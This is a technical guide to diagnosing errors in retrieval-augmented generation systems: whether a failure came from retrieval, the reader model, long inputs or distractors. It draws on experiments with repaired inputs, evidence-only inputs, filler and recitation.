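Leung and colleagues tried to trace errors in more detail on a real system. Their taxonomy has 16 error types in four stages. Their own team labeled the 377 confirmed errors in their dataset, because they found that the work needed people who understood every component. For each error, the annotators chose the earliest stage that had gone wrong, then one or more types within it.

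Their automatic tool starts with the last stage instead. If the share of gold passages that reached the reader is above a threshold, the tool assigns the error to the reader, in the stage called generation. Otherwise it checks whether the reranker lost gold passages that the search had found. If that was not the cause, it uses a language model to check whether the key concepts in the question appear in the gold passages. If they don't, the tool attributes the error to splitting, and if they do, to the search. The table compares the tool with the annotators.

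| Stage | Error types | Annotators | Tool | Both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | passages too small, too large, or cut off from their context | 77 | 83 | 49 |
| Retrieval | missed passages, low relevance, keyword matches that miss the intent | 161 | 127 | 85 |
| Reranking | needed passages discarded, irrelevant ones ranked high | 46 | 45 | 22 |
| Generation | failure to abstain, fabrication, reliance on memory, incomplete answer, misinterpretation, off-target answer, wrong order of events, numerical error | 93 | 122 | 62 |

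Merging the first three rows, so that each error is assigned either to the reader or to an earlier stage, raises agreement from 57.8% to 76%. A tool that always chose an earlier stage would have done nearly as well, because the annotators placed 75% of the errors there. When the tool assigned an error to the reader, the annotators agreed in only 62 of 122 cases. Some of the disagreement is probably because the two procedures check the stages in a different order, so an error with both an early and a late fault can be assigned to either stage.

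The tool matched the annotators' error type only 40.3% of the time. It was fairly consistent, choosing the same type in all ten runs for 388 of the 832 errors it analysed, so getting the same result on repeated runs doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

The individual types are still useful for deciding what to examine by hand. By the tool's count, the largest generation type was misinterpretation, with 178 errors. In one of these, a question asked for two defendants' sentences, and the reader gave one correctly but reported the other defendant's right to appeal instead. Fabrication, which gets most of the public attention, accounted for only 34 errors. None of the 16 types is a long-context error, so an evaluator has to determine separately whether length caused a misinterpretation.

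Comparing logs for the same question in different wordings can show more clearly whether retrieval or the reader failed. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) asked an email assistant 400 questions, then reworded them without changing their meaning and asked again. They recorded whether the search returned the gold email among its top five results. With a retriever that matches words, surrounding the question with chatter cut accuracy by 26 points and the share of gold emails found by 28, so retrieval explains essentially the whole loss. With a stronger retriever and GPT-5.6 Terra as the reader, phrasing the question as a hint cut accuracy by 3.2 points but the share of gold emails found by only 1.8. Even if every lost email had led to a wrong answer, the reader would account for at least 1.4 points.

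They also labelled the 118 cases in which GPT-5.6 Terra had the gold email and still answered wrongly. The most common error was including content that the email did not support. Among the errors that rewording introduced, misreading the request stood out more than declining to answer. When the gold email was missing, the model gave a confident answer far more often than it reported that the fact was absent.

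### Asking the reader to cite its evidence

A log shows what the reader received but not which parts it used. Banerjee and colleagues tried to identify those parts by numbering the lines of the input and asking the reader to return the lines it based its answer on. Suppose the question is which character cannot eat brandade, a salt cod dish, and one line of a long text says that Stuart has been vegan for years. A reader that answers "Stuart" gets credit for the answer, but it gets credit for the citation only if it cites that line.

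Each answer is scored on whether it is correct, whether the reader cited every gold line, and whether it did both (joint accuracy). A wrong answer that cites every gold line points to a use failure. A wrong answer that omits gold lines that were in the input suggests a locating failure.

The test used questions from MULTIHOP-RAG, with inputs that averaged about 58,000 tokens and contained every gold article plus 20 others. The questions were also run with a prompt that asked only for the answer. The first three models answered 50 questions, and the last three, which have downloadable weights, answered 200.

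| Model | Correct, answer-only prompt | Correct, citation prompt | Cited all evidence | Correct and cited all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 86% | 36% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 82% | 10% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 78% | 40% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 88% | 88.5% | 35% | 30% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 54% | 3% | 2% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 75.5% | 48.2% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

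The gap between answer accuracy and joint accuracy was 50 to 74 points for the first three models and 43 to 59 for the others. Banerjee and colleagues report that models often gave a correct answer while citing only one of the two facts it required. These results do not mean that most correct answers came from memory, because the scoring requires every gold line. News articles repeat each other, and a reader that cites the same fact from an unlabelled article gets no credit.

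The wrong answers are more useful for diagnosis, though there are few of them. GPT-5 answered 7 of the 50 questions wrongly, and in 4 of those it had cited all the evidence. For Gemini 3 Flash it was 6 of 11, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 1 of 9. So for two of the three models, about half the errors look like failures to use the evidence. Some answers marked wrong may be correct but in an unexpected form, because the grader matched strings.

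Citation scores need more care when the input comes from a search, because a fact the search missed has no line to cite and the reader model isn't penalized for leaving it out. With the top four search results, GPT-5's joint accuracy was 34%, although the search had returned all the gold facts for only 14% of the questions. Joint accuracy therefore doesn't show that the evidence was complete, and evaluators should report coverage next to it.

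Asking for citations also changed the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 14 points, perhaps because looking for the relevant lines helped it reason, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 21 and Nemotron lost 27. Claude's gain is weak evidence at best, because it is a net 7 answers out of 50. The losses are much larger than the 6 to 7 points of sampling error that Banerjee and colleagues estimate for the 200-question runs. The effect also depends on the task. Nemotron gained 3 to 12 points on a test with facts planted in long texts, although the two prompts in that test differed in more than the request for citations.

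An evaluator who adds a citation request to the prompt is therefore diagnosing a slightly different system, and for some models a much worse one. It seems safest to collect the errors with the system's usual prompt, run the citation prompt separately, and rely on the citations only where both runs gave the same answer.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can examine more than its citations. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traced how information flowed through Llama-3 8B, a small 2024 model, as it answered multi-hop questions from retrieved passages. The study compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers for each of three question sets. It represented each answer as a graph whose points are the model's internal states for each token at each layer, with arrows showing how strongly one state contributes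 to another.

Information passed through longer chains in correct answers than in wrong ones, and these chains drew on more of the input and involved the middle layers more. The chains in wrong answers were also more fragmented, and a few states dominated. Qwen-3 8B showed the same pattern. This fits the idea that wrong answers often come from matching the surface of the text. However, Guo and colleagues gave the model whatever the search returned, so the evidence was presumably missing for some of the 500 wrong answers. The pattern may help flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but it can't yet separate retrieval errors from long-context errors.

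### Errors with two faults, and successes that hide one

If the evidence was insufficient and the answer was wrong, the log supports calling it a retrieval error, but it does not show whether the reader would have answered correctly with complete evidence. In the labelled data from Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on 10 of 63 questions with sufficient evidence, or 16%. If it would have failed at the same rate on the 47 questions where it lacked evidence and did not answer correctly, a perfect search would still have left seven or eight of them unsolved. The true number could easily be higher, because questions on which the search fails are often harder to answer too. A team that counts all 47 as retrieval errors will overestimate how many a better retriever would fix.

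Correct answers can hide the opposite problem. A reader may overlook the passage about Tonga's continent and answer "Oceania" from memory, and the log will still show sufficient evidence and a correct answer. Banerjee and colleagues found signs of this in their planted-fact tests, where questions like the one about brandade required a line about a person and a line of common knowledge about a dish. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the line about the person 65% of the time and the line about the dish only 21% of the time. It may have missed the line about the dish, or it may have read the line but left it uncited because the fact was obvious. To tell which, an evaluator would have to change or remove that line and see whether the answer changed.

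## Ask again with the complete evidence

An evaluator can test whether the missing evidence would have helped by adding it to the input and asking the same question again with the same reader and settings.

### Building the inputs

The closed-book input contains the question and no documents. A reader told to answer only from the documents should decline when there are none, so the evaluator replaces that instruction with a request for the reader's best answer. If that answer is right, a correct answer with documents does not prove that the reader used them.

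The evidence-only input contains all the gold passages and nothing else. The evaluator should format them the way the system would, for example as 256-token passages under the article's title. A whole article would add background that the system never gives the model.

To build the repaired input, the evaluator starts with the exact text the reader received, adds the gold passages that the search missed, and removes the same amount of distractor text to keep the length the same.

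Suppose a system passes 100 passages of 256 tokens to the reader, about 25,600 tokens, and the search found two of the three facts a question needs. The repaired input has three gold passages and 97 distractors, so its length is unchanged. The evidence-only input has just the three gold passages, 768 tokens. If the reader answers correctly from the evidence-only input, either the added fact or the removal of 98 distractors, which makes the input 33 times shorter, may have made the difference. If the reader answers correctly from the repaired input, retrieval was a cause of the original error, because adding the missing fact is the only substantial change.

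| Comparison | What changes | What a newly correct answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved input, then repaired input | Completeness | Missing evidence caused the error |
| Retrieved input, then evidence-only input | Completeness, length and distractors | Missing evidence, length or misleading text caused it |
| Repaired input, then evidence-only input | Length and distractors | Length or misleading text caused it |
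| Closed-book input, then evidence-only input | Whether the reader has evidence | The evidence supplied something the reader did not know |

Repairing an input involves choices that can bias the result. Removing the passage on the Tonga people of Zambia might correct the Luahoko answer even if the inserted passage had no effect, so removing distractors at random is safer than picking them by hand. Readers also use text more reliably in some positions than in others, so the evaluator should try the inserted passage in several places. If k is small, the repaired input may have no distractors left. For example, if a system passes four passages to the reader and the question needs four, the repaired input is the same as the evidence-only input.

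Many reader models answer the same input differently across runs, so the evaluator should also rerun the original input a few times. If 10% of the wrong answers become right without any edit, a repair that corrects 12% has had very little effect.

### What evidence-only scores reveal

Evaluators often treat the evidence-only score as the highest a given reader could reach with better search. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) applies this to two tasks. For extracting a paper's hypothesis, the best search gave an average F1 of 0.50 and the gold paragraph alone gave 0.73. For extracting the statistical evidence, the scores were 0.29 and 0.52. Perfect retrieval added 0.23 on both tasks, so the gain alone would lead to the same diagnosis for both. But better search cannot close the remaining gap to a perfect score,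 which is 0.27 for the hypothesis and 0.48 for the statistical evidence.

*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared inputs in the same way for newer models, using questions about charts, tables and page layouts in PDF files. The models saw images of the pages. The table gives accuracy on 1,452 test questions.

| Model | Question only | Gold pages only | Top 3 retrieved pages |
|---|---|---|---|
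| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4% | 81.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9% | 80.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2% | 74.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6% | 70.5% | 51.7% |

Three pages is a short input, so length probably matters little here. Sourati and colleagues then checked whether the search had found every gold page. When it had, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra did almost as well as with the gold pages alone, but they did much worse when a page was missing. The Gemini models did much worse than with the gold pages alone even when the search had found them all, often citing the right page but reading the wrong value from it. A weaker search cannot explain Gemini's larger drop in performance. Excluding charts, which came from single-page files, the Gemini retriever put 88% of the gold pages in the top three, against 83% for the one used with Claude and GPT-6 Astra.

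Some errors remain even with the gold pages alone. When Sourati and colleagues added typed copies of the tables to the same pages, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 13.2 points on table questions, and from 27.7% to 68.5% on tables from financial reports. The model had the right pages in a short input but could not read them properly, so those errors were neither retrieval errors nor long-context errors.

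However, the evidence-only score is not a strict upper limit. In *Memory Depth and Reconstructed Context Width* (2026), accuracy was 69.7% with the gold evidence alone and 74.2% with the full archive of about 70,000 tokens, although the difference was not statistically significant. Xia (2026) tested open-weight models on matched closed-book, full, retrieved and evidence-only inputs in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*. On synthetic questions, Qwen2.5-14B had an F1 of 0.90 with the evidence alone and 0.98 with retrieved passages.

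Xia points out that annotated evidence may omit neighbouring sentences or other names for the same thing, which a fuller input would include. Xia sorted the HotpotQA questions into 38 groups, and in 9 or 10 of them, depending on the model, evidence alone did no better than no evidence. These groups all consisted of comparison questions, most of which the models already answered well without documents. An evaluator should therefore read the passages to check that they are enough to answer the question before blaming the reader for an evidence-only failure.

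### Testing the claim that retrieval is the bottleneck

Banerjee and colleagues based their paper's title largely on a comparison of this kind. In their citation test, they gave the readers 50 MULTIHOP-RAG questions with every gold article plus 20 others (about 58,000 tokens). They then asked the same questions with the top k passages from a search of the whole news collection. The table gives accuracy when the prompt also asked for citations.

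| Input | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| All gold articles plus 20 others | 86% | 82% | 78% |
| Top 10 passages | 60% | 48% | 44% |
| Top 50 passages | 72% | 70% | 64% |
| Top 200 passages | 76% | 74% | 66% |

The first two rows differ in both completeness and length, but the difference in length strengthens the case that retrieval is at fault. The top 10 passages come to about 2,600 tokens. The complete input was more than 20 times longer, yet the readers scored 26 to 34 points higher with it. Any harm from the extra length would have narrowed that gap. Three open-weight models tested on 200 questions also did better with the complete input, by 13 to 36 points.

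The comparison is weaker as a general claim about RAG because the two conditions used different pools of documents. The search had to find the right articles among 609, while the complete input came with them already chosen. The difference of 26 to 34 points therefore combines errors in finding the right articles with errors in picking the right passages within them. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge much of this in their discussion.

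The distractors differed too. Twenty random news articles are probably easy to ignore, whereas a search returns the passages most similar to the question. The top 200 passages allow a rough test. At about 51,000 tokens they are nearly as long as the complete input, and the search had found all the gold facts for 90% of the 50 questions. If coverage was similar in the 200-question sample, missing facts could account for at most about 10 points of any gap. Without the request for citations, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning scored 75.5% with the complete articles and 51% with the top 200 passages, a gap of 24.5 points. At least 14 of those points would then come from something else, such as more confusing distractors or articles cut into fragments. GLM-5.2's gap was 15.5 points, but the part above 10 points is within the sampling error.

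Banerjee and colleagues also tested the readers with only one dense retriever. They note that reranking, longer passages or a combination of word matching and matching by meaning might do better. Retrieval was clearly the bottleneck with that retriever at k = 10, but another retriever could change the share of errors that come from retrieval.

Results from other retrievers can be hard to interpret, though. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, tested 12 combinations of three retrievers, two rerankers and two readers on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the finance ministry. Combinations that retrieved more of the relevant laws in their top 200 results tended to give worse answers, while those with better reranking tended to give better ones. This is possibly because the readers saw only the top 20 documents after reranking, so the first measure counted laws the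 readers never saw. Three retrievers are also too few to show that better retrieval caused the worse answers.

The result that least fits the bottleneck claim is that GPT-5 often answered correctly without all the gold facts, at k = 10 as well as at k = 4. It scored 60% at k = 10, where the search had found all the gold facts for only 28% of the questions, so at least 16 of its 30 correct answers came without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave at least 10 such answers and Gemini 3 Flash at least 8. In each of these cases, that particular reader did not need the missing gold facts. Of the 50 questions, 37 ask for a comparison or about the order of events, which a reader may be able to guess from half the facts. A closed-book run on the same questions would show how many it could answer from memory or by luck. Asking GPT-5 again with the complete evidence for each question it got wrong at k = 10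 would show how many of those errors retrieval caused.

### Searching the same documents

In a pool-matched comparison, both systems draw on the same set of candidate documents. Banerjee and colleagues studied refusals on 50 questions about research papers from one such comparison, QASPER-MP. Each question had its own pool of 11 papers, the right one and ten others, and the three retrieved paragraphs came from that pool. The original questions assumed that the reader already had the right paper, so Banerjee and colleagues added a short cue to each, such as "In Smith et al." or two or three words from the title.

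Another model, GPT-5, marked each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The points that GPT-5 earned as the reader show how refusals made the overall scores look tied, by costing points on the 38 answerable questions and earning them on the 12 unanswerable ones:

| Input | Answerable (38) | Unanswerable (12) | Total (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 papers | 23 | 1 | 24 |
| Top 3 paragraphs | 19 | 4 | 23 |

With a different layout that grouped the retrieved paragraphs under their papers' titles and abstracts, retrieval scored higher overall than the full papers (0.55 to 0.48) but still lower on the answerable questions. Across five models, the full papers scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the better retrieval layout on those questions.

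A gap of 0.05 on 38 questions amounts to about two points in total, which could easily be chance. The larger run with open-weight models is more convincing. On 150 answerable questions, answers from the full papers scored higher by 0.24 for GLM-5.2, 0.16 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.07 for Nemotron.

Banerjee and colleagues then changed only the search. This time it had to find paragraphs among about 280 papers. A paragraph rarely mentions its own paper's authors or title, so a cue like "In Smith et al." gave the search little to match. The researchers added the paper's title to each paragraph in the index but left the reader's prompt and layout alone. The share of questions with all their gold paragraphs in the top 10 rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. Scores on the answerable questions rose by 0.10 to 0.13 for four of the five readers and by 0.03 for Nemotron. Because nothing else changed, better retrieval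 must have caused the gains.

The gains closed about half of the gap to the scores with the full papers. GPT-5, for example, went from 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 with all 11 papers. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the loss of surrounding text, such as definitions and descriptions of methods. That is plausible, but 39% of the questions still lacked some of their gold paragraphs, so missing evidence could also explain much of the gap.

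In Xia's experiments, the search drew its passages from the same text that the reader saw in the full input, but which of the two gave better answers depended on the dataset. On HotpotQA, the full input beat the top three retrieved passages for all three main models, with an F1 of 0.73 against 0.59 for Qwen2.5-14B. A stronger search narrowed some of the gaps but did not reverse the result. On synthetic texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the retrieved passages did better, scoring 0.98 against 0.54 for the same model. The facts planted in these texts were easy for the search to find but hard for the reader to use in a long text. On HotpotQA's multi-hop questions about Wikipedia, the search more often missed one of the facts. The same reader can therefore have mainly retrieval errors on one collection and mainly long-context errors on another.

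### Small models that fail with the answer in front of them

Complete evidence helps only if the model can use it. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) tested this on models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters. Pandey first asked each model 1,000 questions without any passages and sorted the questions into those the model knew and those it did not. For 756 of the questions, the collection had a passage containing the answer, and Pandey put that passage first in the input.

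With the answer passage, the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had not known, compared with 8.0% with an ordinary search. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 12.8% and the 360-million-parameter model none. Adding the answer passage also made Qwen2.5-7B give wrong answers to 41.6% of the questions it had known.

Pandey sorted 2,588 failures into categories with automatic rules. For the 3-billion model, they included:

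| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant answer | 73% | Calls the Jutland Peninsula "a large body of water" when asked which country it is in |
| Wrong name from the passage | 8% | Names Liam Neeson as the director of *Schindler's List* |
| Refusal | 7% | Says it cannot determine who wrote the music for *Phantom of the Opera* |
| Correct but wordy | 6% | Says the Eiffel Tower was built between 1887 and 1889, when the reference is "1889" |
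| Partial match | 2% | Gives Canberra as Australia's capital, but in a longer sentence |

Refusals made up 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, so a team that took refusals as a sign of missing evidence would misdiagnose many of these failures.

Pandey concludes that for models this small, the main problem is using the evidence rather than finding it. The numbers probably exaggerate the problem because the scoring required an exact match. The last two categories are correct answers that failed for this reason, and counting them as correct raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The same scoring may have inflated the harm to known answers, since a model that puts the right name in a sentence about the passage is also marked wrong.

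The answer passages were also weaker than true evidence-only inputs. Pandey chose them because they contained the answer's words, and some may mention the answer without supporting it. Half of the 1,000 questions came from HotpotQA and need two facts, which one passage often lacks. But the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on those than on the single-fact questions (16.9% against 12.5%), so missing second facts cannot be the main explanation for the low scores.

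Pandey ran the four smaller models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which may have affected the results too. The uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B also scored lower with documents (16.5–17.5%) than without (24.0%), but that test used only ordinary search results, so it does not check the main finding.

A model of nearly the same size did far better in *FaithfulRAG* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). Given the original passages, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 84% of MuSiQue questions and 95.2% of SQuAD questions. The scoring accepted any response that contained the reference answer, and the test included questions the model already knew, but neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of more than 60 points. Pandey's result is therefore better evidence about those particular models and passages than about small models in general.

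### When memory overrides the text

A reader can also have complete evidence in a short input and still answer from memory. FaithfulRAG is a method for making readers follow the text, and Zhang and colleagues developed it after measuring how often they do not. They used versions of MuSiQue and SQuAD passages in which someone had replaced the correct name with a wrong one, and they counted the answer in the altered text as correct. Llama-3.1-8B answered each question twice, once closed-book and once with the passage. They sorted the wrong answers by comparing the two:

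- In an over-confidence error, the two answers are the same, so the reader apparently ignored the passage.
- In an incorrect-match error, the answers differ and the new one appears in the passage, but it is the wrong part of the passage.
- A third case covers all the other errors.

| Share of all questions | MuSiQue | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Over-confidence | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Incorrect match | 5.2% | 7.1% |
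| Other | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| All errors | 32.1% | 30.5% |

If the rule is right, memory therefore accounts for 42% of the errors on MuSiQue and 54% on SQuAD. Knowing which kind of error dominates is useful because a fix for one can worsen the other. COIECD, a method that adjusts how the model chooses its words when the text conflicts with its memory, cut over-confidence errors on SQuAD from 16.4% to 7.2%. But incorrect matches rose from 7.1% to 20.2%, and total errors to 35.0%.

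The rule works well here because the altered passages contradict what the model is likely to remember. Ordinary documents usually agree with a reader's memory, so even a reader that uses them correctly will usually give the same answer without them. An evaluator should therefore apply the rule only to wrong answers on inputs with sufficient evidence. If a reader answers "Polynesia" to the Luahoko question both closed-book and with the complete evidence, the error probably came from memory. If it answers "Oceania" closed-book and "Africa" with the documents, something in the documents misled it.

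Matching answers still don't prove over-confidence. A reader could misread the passage and happen to arrive at the answer it would have guessed anyway, which is quite likely for yes-or-no questions. Refusals need separate treatment because the rule would label a reader over-confident if it declined both times.

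## Ask again with the evidence fixed and the input length changed

To find out whether a long input caused a wrong answer, an evaluator can remove the distractors without adding anything and ask the question again. If the reader now answers correctly, something about the removed text probably caused the error.

Suppose a search returned both passages needed for the Luahoko question among 98 others, about 25,600 tokens, and the reader answered "Africa". Trimming the input to those two passages leaves 512 tokens. If the reader now answers "Oceania", the original answer was a long-context error. But trimming shortened the input, cut the number of documents, removed the passage on the Tonga people of Zambia and brought the evidence closer to the question. Any of these changes could have corrected the answer, and they call for different fixes. A reranker would help with the misleading passage,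 while moving the best passages to the top might be enough if the problem was position.

### Change one property at a time

To tell these apart, the evaluator keeps the gold passages word for word and builds more versions of the input:

| Property | What the evaluator changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | Adds unrelated text to the trimmed input in steps, up to the original length | The evidence |
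| Similarity of distractors | Swaps the passages most like the question for unrelated ones of equal length | Length, number of passages, position of the evidence |
| Number of documents | Swaps many short passages for fewer, longer ones | Length, position of the evidence |
| Position of the evidence | Moves the gold passages to the start, the middle and the end | All the text |
| Document order | Shuffles the distractors | All the text, position of the evidence |

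Changing the input length always changes something else too. Adding text moves the evidence further from the question if the evidence comes first and the question last, and pushes both deeper into the input if they are next to each other. Testing both layouts shows how much the distance between evidence and question matters.

### Filler between the evidence and the question

Du and colleagues used this design to test total length. They put the evidence first, because earlier experiments had found that models use the start of an input most reliably, then filler, then the question. The layout resembles a long chat in which a user describes a problem, talks about other things and finally asks about it. They used four tasks:

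- VarSum lists the values of 50 variables and asks for the sum of three.
- GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The evidence included worked steps.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions. The prompt asked for the option number only, with no reasoning.
- HumanEval asks for a short program that fits a description.

In a separate run, they asked the model to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. The table shows the results with 30,000 tokens of essays by the investor Paul Graham inserted. The last column is the accuracy lost, in percentage points, minus the percentage of problems the model failed to recite. At least this much of the loss must have a cause other than failure to locate the text, even if every failed recitation turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

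| Model and task | Accuracy, no filler | Accuracy, essays | Recited exactly, essays | Loss not due to locating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, VarSum | 96.0% | 11.0% | 83.0% | at least 68 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 87.8% | 75.5% | 89.0% | at least 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | at least 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HumanEval | 57.3% | 9.7% | 89.2% | at least 37 |
| Mistral-7B, VarSum | 68.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% | at least 65 |
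| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 70.6% | 36.4% | 84.6% | at least 19 |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 54.1% | 33.8% | 68.5% | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, HumanEval | 34.8% | 0.0% | 91.0% | at least 26 |

Llama on GSM8K and Mistral on MMLU failed to recite so many problems that failures to locate them could explain nearly all of the loss. In the other six rows, more than half of the loss must have other causes. Much of the loss appeared at shorter input lengths. For example, Llama had already lost 59 points on VarSum at 7,500 tokens.

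Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with fillers that contain nothing to read. One was blank space. Another was masked text, which the model's attention skips entirely, although the model still counts the positions the text occupies. They also put blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question. For Llama-3.1-8B at 30,000 tokens, the losses in percentage points were:

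| Filler | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays between evidence and question | 85.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 47.6 |
| Blank space between evidence and question | 48.0 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 31.7 |
| Blank space before the evidence | 20.0 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 18.3 |
| Masked text between evidence and question | 50.0 | 19.6 | 21.1 | 50.0 |

Keeping the evidence next to the question prevented more than half of the loss caused by blank space on VarSum and a good part of it on HumanEval, but almost none on the other two tasks. Small differences in this table mean little, because Du and colleagues ran each experiment once. With masked text, Llama lost 70 points on VarSum at 26,250 tokens but only 50 at 30,000.

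Larger commercial models from the same period degraded much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3 on HumanEval and none on VarSum. Gemini 2.0 lost about 4 on MMLU and gained 6 on GSM8K. The published table also includes Claude, but its figures for VarSum and HumanEval are identical, so at least one of those rows is probably a copying error.

### Blank space and masking are not neutral

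Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts. Their strongest evidence comes from masked text, which cannot distract a model because the model never attends to it. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, checked whether masking is a fair stand-in for length by comparing masked filler with the same filler left visible.

Each text in Liu's test contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. With 32,000 tokens of visible filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, answered 96–99% of questions correctly. When Liu masked the filler, hiding it from the model, accuracy fell to 48–54%. Liu attributes the drop to the long gaps that masking leaves in the position count, which did not occur in the model's training.

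Liu also reproduced the MMLU result. With 7,500 or more masked tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost 11 to 18 points. But at 4,096 tokens Liu ran the other fillers as well, on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Filler, 4,096 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text, visible | 57.5% |
| Filler masked | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

Blank space was by far the most harmful filler, though it looks like the mildest. So two of the fillers that Du and colleagues used probably overstate the harm of length, at least for small models. This concern does not apply to their essays, which are ordinary visible text and caused the largest loss in six of the eight combinations of model and task. But essays might distract a model as well as lengthen its input, and Liu tested no visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens, so it is still unclear how much of the loss at 30,000 tokens comes from length itself.

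Retrieved passages are visible text, so the evaluator should use visible text as filler too, preferably ordinary passages from the same collection that are unrelated to the question.

### What recitation proves

As with citations, if the reader model answers wrongly but can recite the evidence, it probably failed to use it. If it can't recite the evidence, it probably failed to find it in the input. This test has some gaps.

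It is easier for a model to copy a passage it is told to find than to work out which passage it needs. The recitation prompts that Du and colleagues used on their four tasks named the headed section to copy, so the model did not have to judge which text was relevant. A model given 100 passages without that hint might overlook the passage on Tonga, yet copy it perfectly when asked for "the passage on Tonga". A fairer request lets the model choose the text, as in a later experiment where Du and colleagues asked it to pick the documents most relevant to the question and copy them in full.

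Even when the model recites the evidence, it may not use it to answer. An evaluator can check this by changing the passage to place Tonga in South America. If the model still answers "Africa", it was probably not using the passage.

A failed recitation can also mislead. Under exact matching, one changed comma counts as a failure. Some commercial models occasionally refuse to recite, so Du and colleagues tested recitation only on the two open models. Copying also gets harder as the text grows. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested most of its 18 models on reproducing a run of repeated words with one odd word in it, and every model scored on this task did worse as the run grew towards 10,000 words. Claude Opus 4 declined some of these tasks, in a few cases citing the risk of reproducing copyrighted material. Evaluators should therefore ask for short passages and accept small differences.

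Recitation can also improve accuracy. Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant text, then asked the question again with only the copied text as input. On GSM8K problems padded with 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without the essays. They also tested GPT-4o on two question sets from RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. When asked what type of film both *500 Years Later* and *Manson* are, for example, the model first copied the articles on the two documentaries. On the harder set, accuracy rose only from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier set, it stayed at 88.2% at 128,000 tokens.

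The two-step procedure works as a diagnostic as well. For an error on an input that contained all the evidence, the evaluator checks what the reader copied and how it then answered:

| Copied text | Answer from the copied text | Likely cause of the original error |
|---|---|---|
| Contains all the evidence | Correct | Use failure in the long input, or the reader did not look for the evidence until asked |
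| Contains all the evidence | Wrong | Reasoning, memory or grading, since the reader fails in a short input too |
| Lacks some of the evidence | Wrong | Locating failure, if the reader answers correctly from the trimmed input |

### Distractors that resemble the evidence

Chroma sells search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs are unreliable, but it designed its experiment carefully. It planted one sentence in long texts, tested eight lengths and eleven positions, and checked beforehand that nothing else in the text answered the question.

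One question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The planted sentence said the classmate's advice was to write every week. Chroma then added up to four distractors, which gave a college professor's advice, the classmate's worst advice, a high-school classmate's advice, and advice the writer no longer believed. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others.

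When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

The wording of the evidence also mattered. Chroma wrote eight versions of the planted sentence, some closer to the question's wording than others. In short texts, the better models found nearly all of them. As the text grew, the models' accuracy fell faster on the versions whose wording was further from the question's. The sentence's difficulty cannot explain the decline, because the sentence and the question stayed the same while the length changed. This matters for multi-hop questions because the second fact often shares few words with the question, as with Tonga's continent.

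Chroma found that all 18 models it tested did better when it randomly shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Shuffled filler therefore makes the test a little too easy, so evaluators should keep passages intact.

Chroma also ran a more realistic test, with 306 questions about long chat histories. It compared answers from the full histories, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, with answers from trimmed versions of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did much better on the trimmed version. Letting the models reason before answering improved results on both, but they still did better on the trimmed version. When asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

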